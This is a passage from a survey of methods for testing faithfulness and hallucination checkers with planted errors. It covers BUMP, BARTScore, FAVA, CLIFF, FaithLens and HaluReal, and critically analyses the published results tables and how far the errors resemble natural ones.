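Ma and colleagues conclude that human-written errors are harder to detect than model-written ones. But the faithful summaries also differ, since people wrote those in BUMP and a model wrote those in QAGS-C. Summarisers of the time copied heavily from these articles, so a metric that rewards copying could score well on QAGS-C without detecting many errors. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of BUMP's references may be unfaithful before anyone edits them. Unfaithful references lower the AUC, which is calculated as if every reference were faithful, but as in *GO FIGURE*, they have little effect on comparisons between a reference and its edited copy.

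A low AUC is therefore evidence that a test is hard, but a hard test may not be realistic. Errors of the kind in BUMP, a single mistake in otherwise faithful text, do occur naturally. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used five automatic judges to look for unsupported details in machine-written summary sentences that people had labelled faithful. The judges agreed on at least one such detail in 13.9% of the sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A person reviewed ten of these sentences from each dataset and found real errors in four from the first and five from the second, often one wrong number or missing qualification in an otherwise sound sentence.

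The types of error are less realistic. Coreference errors are common in machine summaries of these articles, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that they made up a larger share of the stronger systems' errors. BUMP's freestyle workers produced only one such error in 196 edits. People who invent an error tend to change a fact and seldom lose track of a pronoun. Telling workers which type of error to make corrects the proportions, but it can't ensure that their coreference errors look like a model's.

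Ma and colleagues also found that the edited summaries are usually less probable under a BART summariser than the summaries BART writes for the same articles. This is weak evidence about the errors, because BART searches for highly probable text, so the unedited references might well be less probable too. BARTScore's consistency compares the edited summaries with those references. The version in this experiment uses a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so a consistency of 91.9% means that the edit lowered the average log-probability in 91.9% of the prescribed pairs. Most of these errors are therefore wordings that the model would not have chosen over the original, unlike the errors a summariser makes itself.

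This also casts doubt on BARTScore's first place. An edit can make a summary less probable because it introduces an error, or only because the crowd worker's word is less expected than the one in the reference. A rare but accurate synonym might lower the score just as much. BUMP can't separate these explanations because all its edits are meant to be errors.

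## How metrics respond to edits that leave the facts unchanged

Most tests with planted errors, including BUMP, don't measure how edits that leave the facts unchanged affect a metric's score, so a change in score could be due to either the error or the new wording.

One crude metric scores each claim by the share of its words that appear in the source. The source is again "Marta Ruiz sold the Lisbon warehouse to Halden Ltd in March 2021".

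| Claim | Supported? | Crude metric | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sold → leased | No | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Lisbon → Porto | No | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| sold → transferred | Yes | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Lisbon → Portuguese | Yes | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The crude metric scores both errors below the exact copy, so its consistency, as BUMP defines it, is 100%. But its score falls by the same amount after the two harmless edits, so the drop doesn't show whether an edit changed the facts.

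*MemWM* (2026) tests three ways of scoring a model's predictions about simulated text environments, such as an online shop. Exact match gives zero to anything that differs from the right answer, so it gave every harmless paraphrase zero, yet it would pass any test made up only of errors. Word overlap was too lenient, still averaging 0.925 after swaps of objects, places or other entities. A metric designed for these environments averaged 1.000 on the harmless edits and 0.151 on the swaps.

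### What surface features can predict

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) examines six metrics for summaries. QuestEval uses question answering, and SummaC-Conv is the version of Laban and colleagues' NLI checker that learns how to combine its scores. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to evaluate text. ChatGPT-DA is a prompt that asks a language model, here GPT-4, for a score.

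They compared these metrics with a small neural network that never sees the text itself, only six measurements:

- the word pairs that the summary shares with the source (ROUGE-2)
- the share of the summary's entities that appear in the source
- the similarity between the BERT vectors of summary and source sentences
- the share of words that are new
- the share of sentences that are new
- the length of the source relative to the summary

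The network was trained on human faithfulness labels from some datasets, including FRANK and the FactCC team's sentences, and tested on others, including Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries and newer summaries by large language models. It did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on document summaries, and better than all three on dialogue summaries. AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA performed better than the network.

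None of the six measurements can show that a source supports a claim. The warehouse sentence gets the same values on five of them with either "leased" or "transferred", and only the BERT similarity could differ. If the network still does well on a benchmark, few of the benchmark's examples can depend on distinctions like this one.

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the metrics themselves rely on surface features. They also trained the network to predict each metric's scores, and its predictions had moderate to strong rank correlations with the actual scores, with the weakest for UniEval and ChatGPT-DA. But even a metric that judged support perfectly would correlate with these features to some extent, because unfaithful summaries tend to contain more new words.

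The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* uses a shallow classifier to sort the test examples into easy ones, for which surface features are enough, and hard ones, which need a closer reading. All the metrics, including the prompted language model, did substantially worse on the hard examples.

Wrong labels could account for part of this drop. Suppose 7% of the labels are wrong, about the rate Seo and colleagues found in published benchmarks, and the classifier judges 70% of examples correctly. If an example counts as hard when the classifier disagrees with its label, about 15% of the hard examples would have wrong labels, compared with 3% of the easy ones. Even a perfect metric would then score about 85% on the hard examples and 97% on the easy ones.

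### Corrections compared with harmless edits

To find out what changes the metrics' scores, Ramprasad and Wallace used GenAudit, a dataset of machine-written summaries in which people had corrected the errors with as few changes as possible. These corrections remove natural errors instead of planting new ones, so a good metric's score should rise. Ramprasad and Wallace also had GPT-4 edit the same unfaithful summaries in ways that should not change the score. It paraphrased them, simplified them, replaced words with synonyms, reduced the variety of the vocabulary, reordered the sentences, or added negations that preserved the meaning.

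MiniCheck, AlignScore and ChatGPT-DA responded most to the corrections. UniEval's score rose less, SummaC-Conv's rose little if at all, and QuestEval's didn't change on average. The gains were modest, about 0.1 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. SummaC-Conv and UniEval responded more to harmless edits than to corrections, so one system's summaries may get a higher UniEval score than another's because of their style. ChatGPT-DA was fairly steady under most harmless edits. Adding negations lowered the scores of all six metrics. Adding irrelevant text can raise a metric's score, sometimes by as much as a real correction does.

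The two kinds of edit aren't quite comparable, because a correction changes a few words while a paraphrase can change every sentence. A metric's score could therefore change more after a paraphrase even if each changed word had less effect. The harmless edits also started from summaries that contained errors, so if GPT-4 dropped a wrong detail while simplifying a sentence, the score should have risen.

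Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, avoided the second problem by having GPT-4o edit human-written summaries. The summaries covered science fiction stories, scientific papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The table shows average scores on 351 summaries of the judgments. SummaC-ZS is the version of SummaC that needs no extra training.

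| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Simplified | Condensed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

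BARTScore, which was the best at ranking BUMP's prescribed pairs, loses more than half its score when GPT-4o replaces some of a summary's words with synonyms. This supports the suspicion that some of its success on BUMP came from sensitivity to unexpected words. It isn't proof, because GPT-4o could replace several words in each summary, whereas BUMP's workers planted a single error.

Average scores can also hide changes, since increases and decreases cancel out. Mujahid and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in each score, and on the judgments AlignScore's scores changed more than any other metric's.

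### When a harmless edit does harm

MiniCheck and UniEval scores hardly change after most of these edits, but they fall by half when GPT-4o adds negations. Mujahid and colleagues read this as a weakness in handling logically equivalent statements, but their own check of the edits suggests that many of the negations changed the facts. They used an NLI model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary. It found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, and in about 5% or less of the sentences for every other kind of edit.

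Their printed example doesn't support their argument that a rewrite can negate single sentences while preserving the meaning of the whole summary. The original says that certain programs for simulating fluids learn from observations, usually in large datasets. GPT-4o's rewrite says the programs "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from small datasets", which is a planted error regardless of what GPT-4o was instructed to do.

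If negation changed the facts in many of the summaries, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct, and a steady score would be an error. AlignScore's average on the scientific answers barely changed after negation, from 0.21 to 0.20, which suggests robustness only if the facts stayed the same.

The same doubt applies to the negation result of Ramprasad and Wallace, who gave GPT-4 a similar instruction. The example they print does keep its meaning. In the original, a writer "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day, and in the edited version the writer did not realise that it wasn't. They think GPT-4 rarely introduced errors, but acknowledge that it may have. An automatic check for contradictions isn't enough to settle this, because it would miss a change from "sold" to "leased".

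### Judges that already know the answer

ChatGPT-DA was the most robust of the six metrics, but Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that it probably relies more on what the model learned in training than on the source. In one experiment, they had the model rate summaries with and without the source article, and the two sets of scores had similar distributions. This evidence is indirect, because the distributions could be similar even if individual summaries got quite different scores.

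A checker can catch many entity swaps without using the source, because most swaps turn a true statement into a false one. If an edit says the actor David Soul is from Amritsar instead of Chicago, a checker can reject the claim using facts learned in training, so catching the error doesn't show that it used the source.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, separated the two explanations by changing the reference as well as the answer. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. In half the cases, they replaced the true reference with another entity of the same type. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google.

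| Judge | True reference, true answer | True reference, false answer | False reference, true answer | False reference, matching false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4 | 95.7 | 74.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.7 | 88.1 | 64.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 92.6 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o looks excellent in the second column of figures, which corresponds to an ordinary entity swap. But in the last column, it rejects nearly three-quarters of the answers that match a false reference. It still uses the reference, since otherwise it would accept the true answers in the third column. GPT-4o behaves as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. A test made of ordinary entity swaps can't reveal this, because the planted error is false and also contradicts the reference.

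Some of the replacements were absurd, such as "126" for the number of University of California campuses. When the replacements were more plausible, GPT-4o accepted 71% of the answers that matched them. Telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference narrowed the gap between its accuracy with true references and with false ones from 37 points to 22.5.

GPT-5 largely avoids the problem on this task, but the task is simple, and Lee and colleagues didn't test summaries or dialogue. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the harder task of answering questions from a passage alone. The newer GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's prior knowledge than when the passage agreed with that knowledge. That experiment tested how well models answer questions rather than how well they judge answers. When GPT-4o judged 50 answers, it agreed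 with people less (kappa 0.79) than they agreed with each other (0.90). It rejected one answer that repeated a passage's dangerous toothache remedies, because the advice was harmful.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence with swapped entities or reversed meaning and asked whether claims were true. A model succeeded if it kept to the correct verdict it had given from memory, without the evidence. On claims the models had consistently judged correctly, DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict 72% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 40%. In a faithfulness test, those verdicts would count as mistakes because the altered evidence would be the source.

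### Pairing each error with a control

These results support a design in which every planted error has a matching harmless edit, made in the same place and of about the same size. Let s be the original claim, s′ the version with the error and s* the harmless version. The effect of the error, beyond the effect of being edited at all, is

[M(D, s) − M(D, s′)] − [M(D, s) − M(D, s*)] = M(D, s*) − M(D, s′)

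The original's score cancels out, so the test compares only the two edited claims. For "leased" and "transferred", the crude metric's result is 0.92 − 0.92 = 0, so it no longer passes. FactCC's back-translations and AdvFact's deleted phrases were also meant to leave the facts unchanged, but they didn't change the same words as the errors did.

The replacement words in an error and its harmless control should be about equally common. Otherwise, BARTScore could score the control higher merely because its word is more common. Someone also has to check that the source supports the control, as the negated summaries show. Verbs and dates often allow a broader term, so "March 2021" can become "May 2021" in the error and "early 2021" in the control. Names are harder, because many have no second form that the source supports.

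A matched control doesn't by itself show that a checker used the source. If the fact was in its training data, the checker can accept the harmless version and reject the error from memory. One solution is to write about people and events that aren't in any model's training data, such as Marta Ruiz and her warehouse. Another is to repeat the test with an altered source, as the passages in *Faithfulness-QA* would allow.

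## FAVA and other methods in which a language model writes the error

A language model can write edits that fit smoothly into a sentence, and it costs much less than paying people. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues paid about $0.008 for each reply that GPT-4 rewrote, while BUMP's crowd workers had earned $0.50 per edit. But the model decides what to change, so somebody has to check that it planted an error and changed nothing else.

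### Filling a gap in a summary

*CLIFF* trains summarisers to prefer faithful summaries to corrupted ones, which it creates using both rules and models. In its main example, the original summary says that a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" is now recuperating well.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A rule swaps the entity | "found emaciated in Bettisfield" |
| BART fills in a hidden entity | "found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire" |
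| BART fills in a hidden relation and its entity | "found dead in London" |
| A summariser rewrites everything from the entity onwards | "found emaciated in Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre" |

BART can fill a gap with any number of words, so it isn't limited to a list of names. When the program hides a relation, BART can change what happened as well as where. But the rest of the summary stays the same, so the edit can contradict it, as when a summary says that a bird was found dead and is recuperating. A checker could reject that summary without reading the article.

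BART isn't given the article when it fills the gap. The program keeps a filled-in entity only if neither the article nor the original summary contains it, and it applies a similar test to relations. This ensures that the wording is new, but the article may still support it. "Wales" would pass if the article didn't mention it, even though Flintshire is in Wales. The *CLIFF* paper also warns that BART's text can drift off topic, which makes the error too easy to detect. The summariser in the last row is given the article, so its errors stay closer to the subject.

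Another of the paper's methods collects summaries in which the summariser gave a low probability to the start of a name or number, and plants no errors in them. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a correct first name that was not in the article.

Hiding relations seemed to train better summarisers than hiding entities, but the evidence is weak. The relation version of a method scored higher on QuestEval in six of eight comparisons, never by more than 0.17 points on a 100-point scale. QuestEval's reliability is also doubtful, because Ramprasad and Wallace found that its average score didn't change when people corrected a summary's errors.

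### FAVA: one tagged error at a time

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had language models plant six types of error in text and trained a model, FAVA, to find and correct them. FAVA checks text against Wikipedia passages it retrieves, so its task is closer to fact-checking than to checking faithfulness to a given source. But in its training data, each text is based on a known passage, and the planted errors depart from that passage.

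The table compares the planted errors with those that annotators found in answers by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models.

| Type | Example | Share of natural errors | Share of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Lionel Messi was born on 12 June (it was 24 June) | 43–56% | 21% |
| Relation | Messi "acquired" the club PSG, instead of "was acquired by" | 3–5% | 20% |
| Whole sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | 16–20% | 15% |
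| Invented | Messi's "famous airplane kick" | 10–17% | 15% |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 6–10% | 14% |
| Unverifiable | Messi likes singing to his family | 6–10% | 15% |

A reader could fix an entity error by changing a single entity. A relation error is a wrong verb, preposition or adjective. Relation errors are rare in the models' answers, so a training set with the same proportions would contain few of them. Planting the error types in roughly equal numbers gives FAVA more relation errors to train on, but its training data then misrepresents how common each type is.

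Each training example takes several steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites a Wikipedia passage as another kind of text, such as a blog post or a speech, using only the information in the passage.
2. A prompt defines one type of error, gives examples and asks a model to insert it. The model tags the words it removes and the words it adds, and names the type. ChatGPT inserts most types, while GPT-4 handles invented and unverifiable statements.
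3. A new prompt asks for another type of error, and the model has to leave the earlier ones in place.
4. A program removes the tags and the deleted words, which leaves the faulty text that FAVA will receive. It also reverses the tagged edits to make the corrected version that FAVA should produce.
5. The program mixes the original passage with four related Wikipedia paragraphs, so FAVA has to find the relevant one.

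In the paper's example, Messi moved to Spain from Argentina at 13. The first error replaces "to" with "from", which reverses the move, and the second adds that he sees his physical therapist every Wednesday.

Mishra and colleagues insert the errors one at a time because ChatGPT confused the error types when a prompt asked for several at once. They had people rate 50 examples from 0 to 2 for following the definitions and for realism, where 2 meant that every error in the passage met the standard. Inserting errors one at a time scored 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for realism, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for all at once. At most 68% of the one-at-a-time passages could have received full marks for realism, given the average of 1.36. One planted error changes the name of a games console from "3DO Interactive Multiplayer" to "3DO Interactive Singleplayer".

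The training set has 35,074 examples. About 30,000 come from Wikipedia passages and average 3.1 errors each, and the other 5,000 come from question-and-answer pairs and average 1.4. Mishra and colleagues report that performance was still improving at 30,000 examples, but by then they had spent their $3,000 budget. They used the set to train Llama 2 7B, which was small even by 2024 standards.

### FAVA's results by type of error

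The test used 902 passages in which students had marked the errors. A system had to identify the types of error in each sentence. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Type | FAVA on ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4 on ChatGPT's answers | FAVA on Llama 2 70B's answers | GPT-4 on Llama 2 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 54.5 | 38.6 | 57.3 | 55.5 |
| Relation | 25.0 | 16.6 | 34.5 | 60.0 |
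| Whole sentence | 66.7 | 17.9 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| Invented | 16.7 | 22.2 | 52.2 | 15.4 |
| Subjective | 70.5 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 2.0 |
| Unverifiable | 35.3 | 17.2 | 43.4 | 25.0 |
| Overall | 48.1 | 34.2 | 47.2 | 42.5 |

FAVA does much worse on relation errors than on entity errors, although its training data contained about equal numbers of each. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test has few relation errors. The systems' recall on relation errors in ChatGPT's answers (33.3% and 41.7%) could come from as few as 12 sentences with such errors. GPT-4's 60% on relation errors in Llama's answers may be based on similarly few examples.

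Some of the other figures are also doubtful. The precision and recall in the paper's appendix imply an F1 of 43% for FAVA on entity errors in ChatGPT's answers, not 54.5%. For Llama's answers, they imply 35% on invented statements and 67% on subjective ones. FAVA still does better on entities than on relations when the implied figures are used.

GPT-4 was given no retrieved passages, which gave FAVA an advantage in the comparison. ChatGPT received retrieved passages, as FAVA did, and scored only 24.4% and 27.8% overall, so FAVA's lead over ChatGPT can't come from retrieval alone. When the task was only to detect whether a sentence contained any error, FAVA scored about 80% on both sets of answers, and GPT-4 scored 61% and 74%.

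People also checked 50 outputs from FAVA, which was trained on planted errors, and agreed with 56% of the errors it marked, compared with 24% for ChatGPT with retrieval. FAVA's corrections still raised an automatic factuality score from 42.5 to 51.8 for biographies written by Alpaca 13B, a weak model, and from 66.7 to 70.0 for those written by ChatGPT.

### Rewriting a chatbot's own replies

Many dialogue training sets use human replies as the faithful examples. If a language model writes the unfaithful ones, a checker can get the labels right by learning to tell human writing from model writing. It would then fail in ordinary use, where a model writes every reply.

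Zhang and colleagues removed this giveaway by having GPT-4 rewrite a chatbot's reply twice. For one version, they told it to make the reply unfaithful with a small edit that would be hard to notice and wouldn't change the length much. For the other, they told it to keep a similar style and make sure the source or the conversation supported every word. Because GPT-4 wrote both versions, authorship doesn't reveal the label.

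Other clues can still reveal which version is unfaithful. In their example, a chatbot says that Robert Downey Jr. starred alongside Jake Gyllenhaal in *Zodiac*, and adds "Quite a gripping film!" The unfaithful version replaces Gyllenhaal with Chris Hemsworth and keeps the remark. The faithful version drops the remark because the source doesn't support it. A checker trained on many such pairs could learn to treat friendly comments as a sign of unfaithfulness.

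They trained T5-base, which has 223 million parameters, on the rewritten replies and tested it on 312 GPT-4 replies that crowd workers had labelled. The first three checkers in the table were not trained on planted errors from these conversations.

| Checker | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares a reply with other replies to the same prompt | 53.6% (question answering), 57.9% (NLI) |
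| G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 for a score | 60.8% |
| SCALE, which runs an NLI check on each part of the source | 68.7% |
| T5 trained on Das and colleagues' entity edits | 62.5% |
| T5 trained on HaluEval, with predefined types of hallucination | 70.2% |
| T5 trained on Zhang and colleagues' rewrites | 76.2% |

The test leaves out replies on which the crowd workers' ratings were less decisive, so it is easier than ordinary use. It also suits the last checker, whose training examples began as GPT-4 replies to conversations from the same dataset. When Zhang and colleagues tested that checker on BEGIN's conversations without retraining it, it scored 51.8%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4 and 45.5% for random guessing. So the method works best in the case it was designed for, when the training replies come from the system that the checker will monitor.

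The labels are much less reliable than these results suggest. People checked the rewrites of 100 replies and found that 5% of the "hallucinated" versions were still faithful and only 51% of the "faithful" versions were actually faithful. GPT-4 had corrected 11 of the 59 unfaithful originals and made one of the 41 faithful ones unfaithful. The checker could still learn from this data because hallucinations appeared in 95% of the "hallucinated" versions but only 49% of the "faithful" ones.

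This also helps to explain why the F1 fell when they replaced one group with the original replies. It fell to 50.9% when the originals were used as the hallucinated examples, which is unsurprising because 59% of them contained hallucinations, not much more than the 49% in the "faithful" group. It fell to 68.3% when they were used as the faithful examples. That drop may be due to comparing rewritten replies with unrewritten ones, but the originals also contained more hallucinations than the rewrites they replaced.

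### Planted errors where natural ones are scarce

Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) worked at the travel company Expedia, whose systems summarise customer calls and hotel reviews and write property descriptions. They had too few natural hallucinations to test a checker, so in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* they used GPT-4o to change a fact in a faithful sentence or add one that the source didn't contain. For example, it changed a booking's price from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars, or added that the price was roughly that of a new iPhone 14.

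Language models then used written criteria to score each text from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). To see how the scores fell, Jing and colleagues took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced one sentence at a time with its altered version. HHEM in the table is a small NLI-based checker.

| Checker | Original | All five sentences with a changed fact | All five with an added fact |
|---|---|---|---|
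| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| HHEM | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| HHEM trained on added facts | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

With one altered sentence out of five, GPT-4's average score fell to 3.23 for a changed fact and 4.13 for an added one. Some of this difference comes from the instructions, which allow a 3 or 4 for unsupported details that wouldn't harm the reader's experience. In a separate test on single sentences, Jing and colleagues nevertheless expected a score of 1 for every planted error. That seems too low for the sentence about the iPhone, which gives the correct price, so a checker could lose marks even if it followed the instructions.

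Training HHEM on planted additions made it much better at catching them, but also lowered its scores for faithful single sentences, from an average of 0.57 points below 5 to 0.90 points below.

Jing and colleagues defend planted errors by arguing that a well-built system produces too few hallucinations to test a checker during its development. Skipping the test would be worse than using planted errors, and software developers routinely invent difficult cases. The team also wrote separate instructions for each kind of text, based on mistakes they had seen or expected, such as mixing up the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. This is a good argument for testing whether a checker flags known mistakes, but it doesn't justify using the results to predict how many natural errors the checker will miss.

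Their further argument, that some planted errors must be realistic because GPT-4 missed them, is weaker. GPT-4 gave full marks to a sentence saying that a card charge would "not" be dropped automatically, when the source said it would. This shows that the error was hard for GPT-4 to detect, but not that a summariser would make it. A more obvious error came from GPT-4o, which added to one summary that a satisfied customer was like Jane Goodall after her research on chimpanzees. Jing and colleagues found such additions funny and conceded that they might be too easy to catch.

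### Checking what the model wrote

A language model told to plant an error may plant none, plant one of the wrong type or mark the wrong words. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, had GPT-4o plant 11 types of error and then check its output against a list of criteria. GPT-4o passed 82.3% of the results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of 1,240 examples by hand, and both accepted only 66.4%.

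These examples seem to come from data that GPT-4o had already passed. If so, about a third of its approvals were doubtful. But the criteria were strict, and an example could fail because its error was of the wrong type. The researchers also disagreed on 19% of the examples, so they jointly rejected only about 14%. They repaired many of the failures by hand for their test set. The 90,000 training examples got only the automatic check.

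Unrequested changes need a different filter. Mishra and colleagues discarded examples in which the model had altered text without tagging it. A program can find these by comparing the untagged words with the original, but it can't tell whether a tagged change made the text wrong. An extra error does little harm if the label covers the whole text, because the text is already unfaithful. It does more harm in FAVA's training data, where an untagged error trains FAVA to leave a mistake uncorrected.

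The writing model's style is harder to filter out, because it can affect every sentence. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried three remedies:

- A model describes the style of the faithful replies, including their length and tone, and the writing model has to follow that description.
- The writing model produces several candidates, and a judge picks the one that best combines a clear hallucination with plausibility.
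- Several models write errors for the same training set, so no single style marks the unfaithful examples.

On one dataset, the style description made the unfaithful replies more like the faithful ones, reducing the average distance between them from 0.291 to 0.256 on a measure that combines meaning and word frequencies. The checkers trained on this data reached an average F1 of 93.8%, but the test replies were made by the same method, and two of the three error types, nonsense and irrelevant content, are easy to spot.

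*FRED* (2025), a method for financial text, also uses several writing models, because its preliminary tests suggested that models inevitably make systematic mistakes when planting errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) has several models score each planted error and keeps it only if every score is high enough. Its edited texts are, on average, about as predictable to a language model as clean ones. That is a sign of fluency, but two sets of texts can have the same average predictability and still be easy to tell apart. A more direct test is to train a classifier on the claims without their sources, as Utama and colleagues did with FactCC's data. Another test is to change the writing model, which barely affected the checkers in *HalluPeer*.

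### FaithLens: filtering labels and explanations

*FaithLens* applies stricter filters to data that already exists. It starts with 35,554 labelled claims from public datasets, some written by people and others by language models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think reads each claim with its source and writes out its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. Three filters then decide which examples to keep:

| Filter | Keeps an example if | Examples removed |
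|---|---|---|
| Label | DeepSeek's verdict matches the existing label | 14,258 |
| Explanation | The explanation makes Llama 3.1 8B more confident of the correct label | 4,363 |
| Diversity | Seeing the example helps Llama with at least half of ten varied test cases | 5,004 |

Only 11,929 examples remain, a third of the original set. The label filter alone removes 40%. Some of the removed examples were probably mislabeled, but DeepSeek must have misjudged others, especially since one of the datasets, ANLI, consists of claims that people wrote to fool NLI models. The filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard example, so it discards both. According to the paper, this can leave too many easy examples, and the diversity filter is meant to compensate.

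The filters still improved FaithLens, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. Its average macro F1 on 12 benchmarks was 86.4% when it was trained with all the filters, 83.5% without the label filter, and 81.2% without any filtering. GPT-5.2, then a leading model, scored 86.1% and cost about 150 times as much to use.

A label filter like this would be riskier for a test set, because it could remove hard examples and make the test easier for other models, as Tang and Qu found with grammar.

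The explanations are useful because a user can't tell from a verdict alone which part of a claim to correct. A further round of training rewards FaithLens when its explanation leads an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B to the right verdict. But an explanation could do that by stating the verdict without citing any evidence. People found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of 120 examples and less informative in 12%, so the reward doesn't seem to have produced empty explanations.

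## Tests of current language models on planted errors

Language models now write many of the planted errors and do much of the checking. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test them as checkers, and their scores depend heavily on what text the researchers give them.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) has two main test sets. In HaluReal, the model gets a passage with altered facts and no source, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. In HaluAgent, it gets the record of an AI agent's work, including the user's request and the output of the agent's tools. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) gave models an edited paragraph from a research paper and the paragraphs around it, but not the original version of the edited paragraph. In *HalluPeer* (September 2026), the model gets a peer review and either the paper under review or passages from it.

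Only HaluAgent and HalluPeer test faithfulness in the strict sense. HaluReal and SciHallu mostly test whether a model recognises a statement that is false or out of place.

### Altered facts without a source

HaluReal starts from Wikipedia passages and question-and-answer datasets in English and Chinese. Three open-weight models changed names and numbers in them or added invented details, but no edit targets a verb. Each edit has a grade:

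| Grade | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Unrelated names, large shifts in numbers | An Israeli duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 |
| Moderate | Similar names, medium shifts | An Indian actress becomes Bangladeshi |
| Subtle | Closely related names, small shifts, sometimes an added detail | A song from 1941 moves to 1942, and its run of 29 weeks becomes 28 |

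After the models filtered the examples, people checked 100 text examples in each language. They judged all of these examples and about 98% of the individual edits to be valid.

The team tested 14 models on about 1,000 altered and 1,000 clean passages in each language. No passage appeared in both versions. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point. The table gives English results for six of the models and for HaluAgent. Newer models have since appeared.

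| Model | HaluReal accuracy | HaluReal span F1 | HaluAgent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 28.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 52.8% |

GPT-5.4 trails Gemini 3 Flash by ten points on the passages but matches it on the agent records, where the model is given the evidence. This fits the idea that HaluReal measures knowledge. In the same study, models that made fewer factual mistakes in their own Chinese descriptions also located more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.83), which fits the same idea.

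Averaged over all 14 models, recall on HaluReal was 87.5% for obvious edits, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. These figures overstate how well the models did overall, since their average accuracy was only about 65%. Half the passages were clean, so if the models scored about 82% of the available points on the altered passages, they must have scored about 48% on the clean ones. This means they often flagged clean text or were unsure about it.

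### Why "subtle" is not the hardest grade

The grade describes the size of the change, not how hard it is to detect. Some subtle passages also contain a second kind of error, because a separate prompt adds an invented detail to a passage that already has altered facts. In the song example, the invented detail is that the December 1946 issue of *Variety* "explicitly confirmed" the song's ranking and credited its unusual modulation for its long run. A model that can't determine whether the song dates from 1941 or 1942 may still treat that sentence as doubtful, which is enough for a correct verdict.

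Invented details may also be easier to correct, since the instructions let a model simply delete them. Models corrected 81.7% of the subtle errors they located, the highest rate of the three grades.

The number of errors also varies. For the Wikipedia passages, the team selected 10%, 25% or 60% of the names and numbers for editing and combined these shares with the grades at random, so a subtle passage can contain more errors than an obvious one. The published results don't separate these explanations. The order might also change if the models had the source, because a reader with the original can see at once that 1941 has become 1942.

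### Noticing an error and locating it

On moderate edits, the models marked the planted errors with an average span F1 of 39.5%, about half their recall. Another language model judged what counted as a match, so small differences in where a mark begins or ends should have little effect on the score.

Part of the gap comes from the measures. A passage with four planted errors counts as detected if the model finds one, but a high span F1 requires finding most of them. False marks lower span F1 but don't change recall.

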